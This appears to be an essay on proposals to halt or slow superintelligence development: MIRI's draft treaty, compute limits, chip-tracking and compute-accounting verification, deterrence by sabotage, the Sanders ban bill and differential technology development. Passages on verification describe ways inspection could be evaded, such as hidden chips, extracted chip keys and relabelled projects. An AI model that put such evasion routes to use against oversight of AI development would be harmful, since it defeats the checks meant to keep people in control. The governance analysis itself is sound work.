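In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a system will be that capable, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

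The table lists the proposed limits and how long 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would take to reach each one. Sixteen is the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored site.

| Training run | Proposed rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve | A week to two years |
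| Over 10²⁴ | Forbidden | More than two years |
| Over 10²³, to modify a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden | More than ten weeks |

By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models using more computation than the main limit allows. One of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another at that scale without a special exemption.

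Owners of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to place them in monitored facilities. They would still own the chips and could use them for permitted work, such as running existing chatbots. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to their final site.

The treaty would restrict research too, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. The restrictions would cover improvements in training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Medical AI and other specialised systems could continue. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop progress made without larger training runs.

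The halt would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades. Governments might lift it once researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The treaty would therefore be a moratorium, but the condition for ending it might never be met. Several governments would also have to agree on whether it had been met, and some would have strong reasons to want the halt to end.

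### Could two countries restrain the rest?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but other countries didn't, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that extends the pause to the whole world.

One proposal claims that if the United States and China were both very worried about superintelligence, a coalition they led could bring in every other potential developer or suppress its work. Members could own AI chips and buy new ones. Outsiders would lose access to chips and the machines that make them, and might face sanctions. If those measures failed, members could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a justified attack as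 aggression.

The supply of chips gives this claim some support. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the necessary memory. A country outside the treaty would struggle to replace all of these. But the coalition would need the cooperation of the countries where these companies operate, and China is developing its own supply chain.

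Nuclear weapons are a less encouraging precedent, since four more countries acquired them even though both superpowers wanted to stop their spread. Scher and colleagues want a stricter treaty for AI because they think a single superintelligence built outside the treaty would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

The ban would be harder to leave than the nuclear or landmine treaties. A country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it left. The other members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. But a country that has decided to break the ban might ignore these rules, and nobody could safely enforce them against a large nuclear power.

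The two leading countries, the United States and China, could also each protect their secrets by blocking inspections of suspected sites on their own territory. Such an inspection would need the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, and at first they would be the only members. Permanent members of the Security Council have a similar power under the Biological Weapons Convention. If one country blocked an inspection, the other could still use spies and satellites, and inspectors would already be at the declared sites. The remaining danger would be a hidden site that one of the two governments wanted to protect.

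The risk of a breach would also add up over the years, as with any long ban. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the two has a 1% chance of breaking the treaty in any year, and everyone else combined has a 2% chance. If these risks are independent, the treaty has about a 45% chance of lasting 20 years and about a 2% chance of lasting a century.

### How inspectors would look for violations

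Inspectors would first have to find the chips. An H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, so 100,000 of them are hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. Sales records would help, but smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

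Chips could also report their own locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that exchange signals with servers around the world. The response times would show roughly where each chip was. Every chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and someone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Current chips are not secure enough to resist a determined government.

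Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. In compute accounting, a data centre records every job it runs, and inspectors rerun a sample to check the records. The aim is to leave too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden training run, which requires very accurate records. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 95% of them, the other 360,000 would still be enough for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, which takes about 280,000.

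Inspectors could instead require hardware limits that make forbidden training difficult. Training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while running a chatbot only requires sending out text. A data centre could connect its chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The groups could still run existing models, but they would struggle to train a large one together. Data centres could possibly do this soon with minor changes to existing equipment. The limits would become less effective if researchers found ways to train across slow connections, which is one reason the draft treaty restricts that research.

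A longer-term solution is to attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip, which could record the chip's activity or block forbidden connections. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for existing chips in under two years. The draft treaty relies on an estimate that a version secure against competent governments would take two to five years. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access to data centres and would have to switch off any chips they couldn't check.

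None of this would detect a few researchers developing a new method on ordinary computers. The treaty would have to rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum for themselves and their families. Leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, and perhaps a few hundred are essential to the most advanced work, so governments could keep track of many of them. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a government can keep thousands of employees quiet for a long time.

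A slowdown can tolerate more cheating than a ban. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a company that cuts the share of its computing power spent on making AI more capable from 66% to 20%. They argue that basic accounting would be too easy to evade, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. Even if a company hid that much of its computing power, most of the slowdown would remain. But a company with a million H100s could use 60,000 hidden chips to carry out 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit, in about 20 days.

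Auditors would also need to agree on which work to count. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that counting all of a company's work would be simplest and hardest to evade, but would restrict its safety research. They propose exempting some work while counting doubtful cases as capabilities research. Companies would still have a reason to relabel their projects as exempt.

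### Does the chip chokepoint hold?

The chokepoint weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly this happens in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They used three families of models, each trained in much the same way, to work out how much ability extra computation adds. They attributed any improvement that extra computation couldn't explain to better methods.

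Their central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of six each year. The draft treaty used an earlier estimate of a factor of three. But results differed so much across the three families that the true figure could be anywhere from no improvement to a factor of fifty. The next table shows the effect of each rate if it continued.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until a result that took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁴ | Chips needed in two years to do the work of 10,000 today |
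|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 10,000 |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 1,100 |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 280 |
| Fiftyfold | 1.2 years | 4 |

If methods improve at the central rate, a project that inspectors could probably find today would fit within two years in a site small enough that they would probably miss it. The research restrictions are meant to slow this improvement. Limits on chips would help too, because researchers need a great deal of computing power to test new methods. The historical rate comes from a period when companies were spending heavily on both research and chips, so it probably overstates how fast methods would improve during a halt, though by how much is unknown.

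Figures from Anthropic suggest that the necessary computation was already lower than many people thought. In December 2026, Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that some of these models advanced the frontier and that many took far fewer operations.

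On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, since unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. A reply noted that the statement covered only most of the year's models, so the strongest ones may have used more computing power.

Under the draft treaty's assumptions, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months. They would cost around $300 million at 2025 prices, which many governments and companies could afford. A site that size is also close to the smallest that intelligence agencies could probably find. But its owners would also need Anthropic's methods, and Anthropic's models are not superintelligent. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. These figures make it harder to set a safe limit, but they don't show that controlling chips is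 no longer useful.

Open-weight models would also make a ban harder to enforce. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy and modify the model. The draft treaty would forbid modifications above a certain size, but someone with 16 unmonitored H100 chips could reach that limit in about ten weeks. Each powerful model that companies publish before a ban therefore gives a secret project a better starting point.

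The draft also assumes that running existing models is fairly safe. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that these models couldn't contribute much to building superintelligence. That is now harder to assume. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. If existing models can do that research, inspectors would have to monitor how people use them, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues warned that waiting would make such intrusive monitoring necessary.

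### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. They proposed a way to restrain rivals without a ban. They argued that countries would not keep a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want many of the abilities that make AI dangerous and countries would suspect each other of cheating.

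The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that countries will threaten each other's AI projects rather than agree to a ban. If one country came close to an AI that could give it lasting dominance, its rivals would try to disable the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Each country would have less reason to attempt a bid for dominance because it would know the bid would fail. The paper also proposes controls to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists and rogue states.

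Deterrence needs no treaty and little trust, since one strong power can threaten a project even if others refuse to help. But deterrence has to restrain every actor able to build superintelligence, and rivals must notice each dangerous project in time. A site with 100,000 H100s could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. More efficient training would shorten that time and make smaller sites dangerous, which would weaken deterrence for the same reason it would weaken a ban.

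Countries would also find it harder to recognise when to act than they do with nuclear weapons. A country can tell that someone has fired a missile, but a training run for superintelligence might look like one for a commercial chatbot. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, since the most alarmed power may attack a project that the others consider harmless. Bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of the model elsewhere or the researchers' knowledge, and the bombed country might respond with nuclear threats.

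Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended agreed steps of escalation, data centres built far from cities, and more openness about AI projects to reduce misunderstandings. These measures would require some of the same cooperation as a treaty. The draft treaty, in turn, includes sabotage and air strikes as a last resort. The proposals differ mainly in what they allow before anyone uses force. The treaty would ban training runs above a fixed limit, whereas deterrence would let countries keep developing AI until a rival felt threatened enough to act.

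### Would a halt be worth its costs?

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since governments already take strict precautions against much smaller dangers. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A critic could point out that most gave a lower figure.

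The case for a halt also depends on its chance of working and its drawbacks, not just the size of the danger. If a halt had a 30% chance of lasting long enough, and would then cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%, it would lower the overall risk by only 2.4 percentage points, before counting any new dangers or drawbacks. The draft's supporters acknowledge that it would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt investors and risk exposing military or commercial secrets.

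Some critics would prefer a short pause later, when AI systems might be able to solve alignment problems themselves. After a five-year halt starting in 2026, researchers would still be using roughly the AI of 2026, whereas a later pause could use more capable systems. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably tell when a system is about to become dangerous, and that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to help. The critics' case depends on how useful those systems will be before they become dangerous, and the case of the ban's supporters depends on how much researchers can learn without them, neither of which can be measured yet.

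A halt could also make a later breach more dangerous. If factories kept producing chips while training stopped, a country that broke the treaty would have far more computing power than at the start and could make a sudden leap. Under the draft, the executive council could limit chip production to reduce this danger. The draft's supporters considered destroying existing chips, which might give the world a decade to respond to a breach, but decided that this would sacrifice too many benefits.

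Monitoring researchers and data centres would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would be worse, because whoever controlled it, perhaps fewer than ten people, might gain unmatched power. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its builders could control it, but less so if it is decades away, since the monitoring would begin at once.

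### Permanent bans and conditional slowdowns

Most supporters of a ban want one that could be lifted. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for one. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

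*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence differently from the draft treaty. It includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This definition could cover systems far too weak to destroy humanity. It also requires regulators to judge a system's abilities, which they may be able to do only after a company has trained it.

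A law like this would bind people and companies under American jurisdiction. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere, but it couldn't make other countries agree. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt alone might gain about six months. The halt might still help negotiations by showing that the United States would accept the limits it asked of others. A later Congress could repeal even a permanent ban if political support faded.

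Employees of several leading AI companies endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). His statement supports a long halt, but not necessarily a permanent one.

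AI companies have mostly discussed slowdowns, which they call "pacing", as in the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Their earlier promises concerned their own conduct and didn't depend on what competitors did. Sanders' office points out that Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause or delay new models if its safeguards fell behind. In 2025, OpenAI and Meta also said they would stop development if they could no longer continue safely. Each company, however, would decide for itself when its condition had been met.

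Anthropic has since committed to greater openness on its own, but has linked a general slowdown to cooperation. It has published figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged companies to coordinate on a slower pace, and Anthropic expects its figures to change if they do.

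In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. Companies could adopt the limits one by one, without a treaty, but a company that stopped at a limit would risk falling behind any that didn't.

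Kaplan replied on 4 December that he was eager to work on shared measures, and published Anthropic's figures. But he warned that pretraining loss has drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't capture gains from the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its finished models much more capable.

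机器之心 reports that Anthropic's figures also included three unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the November model was markedly more capable than the company's best public model. A limit that applied only to released products would not cover such systems. A company could keep using them for its own research, including research on their successors.

Even if all the leading companies kept to a common limit, others would have time to catch up. Like any partial slowdown, the limit would still give researchers some time to work on safety.

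### How governments have responded

The United States and China have not agreed to anything close to the draft treaty. Cappelletti reported in September that President Trump had resisted calls for more government oversight, which put him at odds with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The Sanders bill was also unlikely to get through a Congress that had struggled to pass much milder rules.

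Neither country signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web, the signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so even if everyone had signed, the agreement would not have stopped anyone from building superintelligence.

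Two weeks later, Al Jazeera reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. This is much less than a ban, but it could help governments start on the early steps that Scher and colleagues suggest, such as emergency hotlines, shared information about large data centres, and joint tests of inspection methods. The United States and China could begin these without first agreeing on how dangerous superintelligence is or how long a halt should last.

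## Which risk-reducing options does the penalty favour?

A plan that one defector can ruin has to offer much more than its alternatives to be worth choosing. On this basis, Bostrom argued in a 2002 article that bans are often unrealistic because some people will evade them. People do have some influence over how fast each technology develops and the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies.

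The aim is to shorten the period in which a weapon exists and a defence doesn't. Suppose a weapon will arrive in 20 years and a defence in 30, and each year between them carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 18%. Either bringing the defence forward or delaying the weapon by five years cuts it to about 10%. But a single donor can pay for faster research on the defence, whereas delaying the weapon takes the cooperation of most of the people working towards it.

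For biotechnology, Bostrom wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted to delay the development of biological weapons as long as possible. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack. He also recommended some protective work unrelated to competing technologies, such as searching for asteroids that might hit the Earth, which one space agency can do alone.

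Yudkowsky's classification supports the same conclusion, since speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, slowing a bad one is majoritarian, and halting it is unanimous. He advised people to work out how much they can speed up or slow down technologies, and then to ask which ones they would like to come first. The test is whether one technology helps with the dangers of the other. He thought safe AI would help people deal with nanotechnology, while the powerful computers nanotechnology could provide would make AI easier to build without making it safer.

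*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of risk-reducing technology. Defensive technologies block the harm, as vaccines do. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as with the replicators that can't copy themselves without a central server. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as wind and solar power do when they replace coal. A good substitute can also keep a ban from failing, because countries give up less by complying, as they did with CFCs. An earlier version of the paper adds that the approach can still help when a harmful technology is already widespread.

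### Can people steer progress, and can defence keep up?

To change the order in which technologies arrive, people have to foresee what each will do and be able to affect its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. The mathematician John von Neumann was more doubtful, arguing in a 1955 essay that useful techniques and harmful ones, which he compared to lambs and lions, are too closely related for anyone to separate (quoted in Nielsen's 2024 *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*). The Australian mousepox research is an example of this problem, because work on pest control revealed how to make a virus deadlier.

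Bostrom treats an advance as neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes it and gains a lead over its likely enemies. That exception is hard to apply because most governments consider themselves responsible.

Protective work may be harder to speed up than dangerous work, even when people can tell the two apart. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that AI may accelerate research on AI's abilities more than research on its safety, because safety is harder to measure.

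Defences have often come later than the weapons they protect against. Yudkowsky noted that guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, and that armies used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives two reasons to expect the same with AI. An engineered germ can spread faster than researchers can develop a cure, and the operators of power grids and similar systems sometimes leave known software flaws unrepaired for years.

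A strategy that relied entirely on defences would also need a working defence against every serious threat, much as some proposals need every actor to comply. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives this as a reason for pessimism about relying on defences. If there were five kinds of weapon and each defence had an independent 80% chance of working, the chance that all five worked would be 33%.

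Then people have to use the defences. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, argue that computer scientists have known most of the techniques for building secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s. Few organisations use them, because that would mean rebuilding software and equipment worth trillions of dollars. Peterson and colleagues expect that frightened organisations would respond to a major attack by spending even more on familiar methods that don't work. The three writers prefer to introduce secure systems gradually, much as building codes require owners to strengthen old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate.

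A good defence can even be dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a leading military power might strike first if it expected its rivals to develop defences that would take away its advantage.

These problems make protective technology less valuable, but not worthless. It often works best when somebody also slows the danger. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a race between technology that helps countries build nuclear weapons secretly and technology that helps others detect them. If AI has only a limited effect on weapons technology, a very large investment in detection cuts the ten-year risk of a secret programme succeeding from 17% to almost zero. If the effect is larger, the risk falls from 26% to 13%. But if AI transforms weapons technology, the risk is still 39% after the investment. In that case, extra spending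 on detection achieves little, and governments would have to slow the spread of the technology or reduce countries' desire for a bomb.

### Comparing a ban, a slowdown and a local project

Suppose a government can support a universal ban on a dangerous technology, a slowdown, or a local project such as developing a defence. The numbers in the table are invented. Each plan's expected reduction in risk is the amount of risk it would remove if it succeeded, multiplied by its chance of success.

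| Plan | Risk removed if it works (percentage points) | Chance of success | Expected reduction (points) | Added risk from a failure that would cancel the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal ban | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slowdown | 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Local project | 0.5 | 60% | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The slowdown ranks first, although the ban would remove five times as much risk if it worked. The ban would rank above the local project if its chance of success were above 3%, and above the slowdown if that chance were above 6%. Few people can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 6% chance, so nobody should be very confident in this ranking.

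This calculation also leaves out what the plans cost. If the slowdown cost $300 million and the local project $50 million, the local project would reduce risk three times as much per dollar. But a small research field may be unable to use more than $50 million, so a funder with $350 million could pay for both plans rather than spend everything on the local project.

A failed campaign for a ban might still persuade governments to slow the technology down. If failure had a 25% chance of producing the slowdown, the expected reduction from seeking a ban would rise from 0.2 to 0.69 points, which is more than the 0.6 from seeking the slowdown directly. But the Baruch Plan collapsed without leaving even limited controls in place, so campaigners can't assume they will get a weaker version of what they ask for.

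A failed attempt can also do harm, for example by driving research underground or giving cheats a head start over countries that kept their promises. This matters most for the ban because it will almost certainly fail. As the last column shows, the ban loses all its expected value if failure adds an average of 0.2 points of risk. Failure would have to do about four times as much harm to cancel the gain from either of the other plans.

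A successful ban also does harm, because people lose the benefits of whatever they ban. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) mentions that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. A ban could also block protection against other catastrophes. If the banned technology would have removed 4 points of risk from other sources, a successful ban would remove only 6 points overall, and its expected reduction would fall to 0.12. Bostrom counts a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential disaster in itself. A ban on one device falls far short of that, but a ban on all the research that might lead to the device could come closer.

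A slowdown gives up less than abandoning a technology for good, because people still get the technology eventually and may learn something useful while they wait. Suppose a technology can't be withdrawn once people adopt it, and it has an 80% chance of being worth 100 and a 20% chance of doing 300 worth of damage. Adopting it now is worth 20 on average. If waiting five years would reveal whether it is beneficial or harmful, and the delay reduced the benefit from 100 to 90, waiting would be worth 72 on average.

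*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) develops this idea with a model in which people learn about a technology both by using it more widely and by letting time pass. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company developing the technology knows or wants. It gets the best guaranteed result by capping how fast the technology can grow and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Among the policies with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. However, the model has a single regulator that can enforce its rules, and the world as a whole has no such regulator.

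The plans can also support one another. Suppose the local project developed better ways to detect cheating that raised the ban's chance of success from 2% to 6%. That would be worth 0.4 points, more than the 0.3 the project achieves by itself, so comparing the plans separately would miss most of the project's value.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how this could work for two countries that pause advanced AI. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarts can get ahead. The other country then has less time to respond and needs stricter monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of them. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. If both countries also do extra safety research that the other can verify, the pause can last about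 26 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last about 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause isn't worth starting. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, but they show how a modest research project on inspections could make a much larger agreement possible.

### When only the careful hold back

A plan for universal restraint often ends with only the more careful actors taking part, which can be worse than no restraint. Suppose five laboratories are equally likely to be the first to build a powerful technology, and only the first one matters. Three are careful and would each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster if they were first, while the other two are careless and would each have a 25% chance. The overall risk is 13%. If the careful laboratories stop, one of the careless ones will be first, and the risk rises to 25%.

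But holding back does reduce the risk if every laboratory would otherwise build the technology and any of them could cause the disaster. With all five working, the risk is about 52%. If the three careful ones stop, it falls to 44%. Careful actors deciding whether to hold back therefore need to know whether doing so would remove a source of danger or only change who builds the technology first.

Even when being first matters, a leader can use some of its lead to be more careful. In Gan's model, the rival country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Both figures are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Fitting the model to them implies that about 81% of the rival's initial progress comes from copying the leader. As the rival closes the gap, it has less to copy and must rely more on its own slower research, so a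 leader may have more time than its lead suggests. But if the rival had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan finds that a monthly limit on risk in the leading country makes that country's own AI safer but raises the risk to the world. The limit slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most powerful and the rival has a chance to catch up. Restricting what the rival can copy would give the leader more time.

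Physicists tried something like that before the Second World War. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear chain reactions because it might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the effort failed. By 1940, many American physicists were holding back their results. Grace notes that some sent papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first but asked the editors to delay publication. One unpublished finding was that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had tested impure graphite and rejected it, so they relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Restraint by a few groups probably helped, even though it was too late to keep the basic discovery secret.

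A careful actor can also use its time to make its rivals safer. In one of Grace's models, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of trapping humanity in a mediocre future. A careful team faces a rival that puts all its effort into speed. If the careful team also focuses only on speed, it has a 50% chance of winning. If it works only on safety, it will certainly lose, but the rival will get half the benefit of its work. The careful team does best to work only on safety, even though the rival would make somewhat worse use of a safe AI. This result depends heavily on how much of the safety work the rival would use.

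Holding back may also change how rivals behave. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races to build AI as capable as humans, its opponents become more likely to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support. Players in its simplified AI race made choices that depended on what their opponent had just done, so one side's care may encourage the other's. But players who were behind were more inclined to take the unsafe option, so a careful company that slows down and loses its lead may be tempted to give up its own precautions.

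Restraint by careful actors is most useful when they are well ahead, their rivals depend on their work, and they have a plan for using the time it gains them. If they are level with careless rivals who can do everything themselves, holding back may achieve little and could easily make things worse.

### A hard plan may be the only adequate one

Supporters of bans can reply that an easy plan is no use if it can't solve the problem. Nielsen discusses "dominant recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to cause a catastrophe that are extremely hard to defend against. His extreme example is a recipe for making a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He thinks such a recipe is implausible, but if one were possible, the only protection would probably be to stop the research that led to it. Slowing the research would only delay the disaster, and no local project could develop a defence.

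This is a good reason to change the numbers in the comparison, but not to stop comparing. If the slowdown and the local project would only postpone the same catastrophe, they might remove no risk in the long run. The ban would then be the best of the three, even with a 2% chance of success. But its supporters would have to show that the other plans are useless and that the ban would last, since a ban that held for 30 years would also only postpone the catastrophe.

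A delay can still be valuable if people use the time well. Grace points out that a one-year delay gives humanity eight billion extra person-years, and only a tiny part of that has to go into useful work. Governments can change, and so can public opinion, as it did within weeks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Yudkowsky was more sceptical in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), where he asked what a delay of three months or two years would be for if everybody died at the end anyway. He also feared that governments would respond to public alarm about AI by rushing to build it first.

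Bostrom's rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. By that rule, a plan with a 2% chance of removing the whole danger can be worse than one with a good chance of removing part of it, even if the first is the only plan that would fully solve the problem if it worked.

### Local plans have hidden requirements too

A local plan can look easier than it is if people count only the first step. A small group can design a vaccine, but factories have to make it, governments have to approve it and the public has to accept it. If the local project in the table had a 60% chance of producing a defence but only a 50% chance of then getting people to use it, its chance of success would be 30% and its expected reduction would fall to 0.15 points, slightly less than the ban's.

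Some defences need nearly as much cooperation as a ban. Peterson and colleagues describe an "active shield" against nanotechnology weapons, a worldwide network of devices that would detect attacks and respond automatically. They think an open design could make people trust it. But they also want countries to switch it on at the same moment, since nobody would want a rival to control it alone. So although one team could design such a shield, deploying it would take an international agreement.

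Yudkowsky's plan for a Friendly AI was local in that it needed only a small group to build the AI, but everyone else would have had to accept it or been unable to stop it. Grace argues that people concerned about AI applied a double standard, because they were willing to spend many years on an enormously difficult technical problem but almost immediately dismissed a slowdown as too ambitious.

That is a fair complaint, though it doesn't show that the two kinds of plan are equally hard. A research team can try another idea when one fails, and it can produce something useful without achieving its main goal. Negotiators may wait years for another chance after a treaty fails. Part of the discount on bans is therefore justified, but the local plan should also be discounted for its own hidden requirements.

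### Can pessimism make cooperation fail?

In introducing his 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky passed on a warning from Andrew Critch, another researcher concerned about AI risk. Gloomy predictions about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who believe coordination is impossible won't try it.

A game from Grace's article shows how this can happen. Two players each decide whether to build a dangerous AI. A player who builds loses 1, and if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose 10. If they survive and only one has built, that player takes 10 from the other. The table gives one player's average payoff.

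| This player's choice | The other refrains | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best to copy the other. With these payoffs, refraining makes sense only if a player is more than 80% confident that the other will refrain too. Suppose both players are 85% confident and therefore refrain. Then a widely read article claiming that such agreements never last lowers their confidence to 75%. Both now build, which makes the article appear right, even though neither player has changed its mind about the danger.

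In this game, beliefs about whether the other player will cooperate decide the outcome only when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below that range, each player would build regardless of what the other did, and above it, neither would build. Grace concludes that people shouldn't assume they are in an arms race, since many plausible numbers give a different game.

Grace also criticises people for treating limited obstacles as absolute. They assume that a rule is worthless if it doesn't stop every project, or that a delay is worthless if it doesn't last forever. People who reason this way dismiss an option as impossible when they should only rate it much lower. Grace suggests that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories might be enough for a worthwhile slowdown. By 2026, leaders of several of those laboratories were discussing limits on the pace of development,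 which would have seemed unlikely to many people in 2021.

Cooperation doesn't always need a treaty either. Grace notes that almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody would gain from it. Most people would avoid a technology for the same reason if they knew it would probably kill its builder. Countries might also adopt similar laws separately because they have similar worries, as many did with human cloning.

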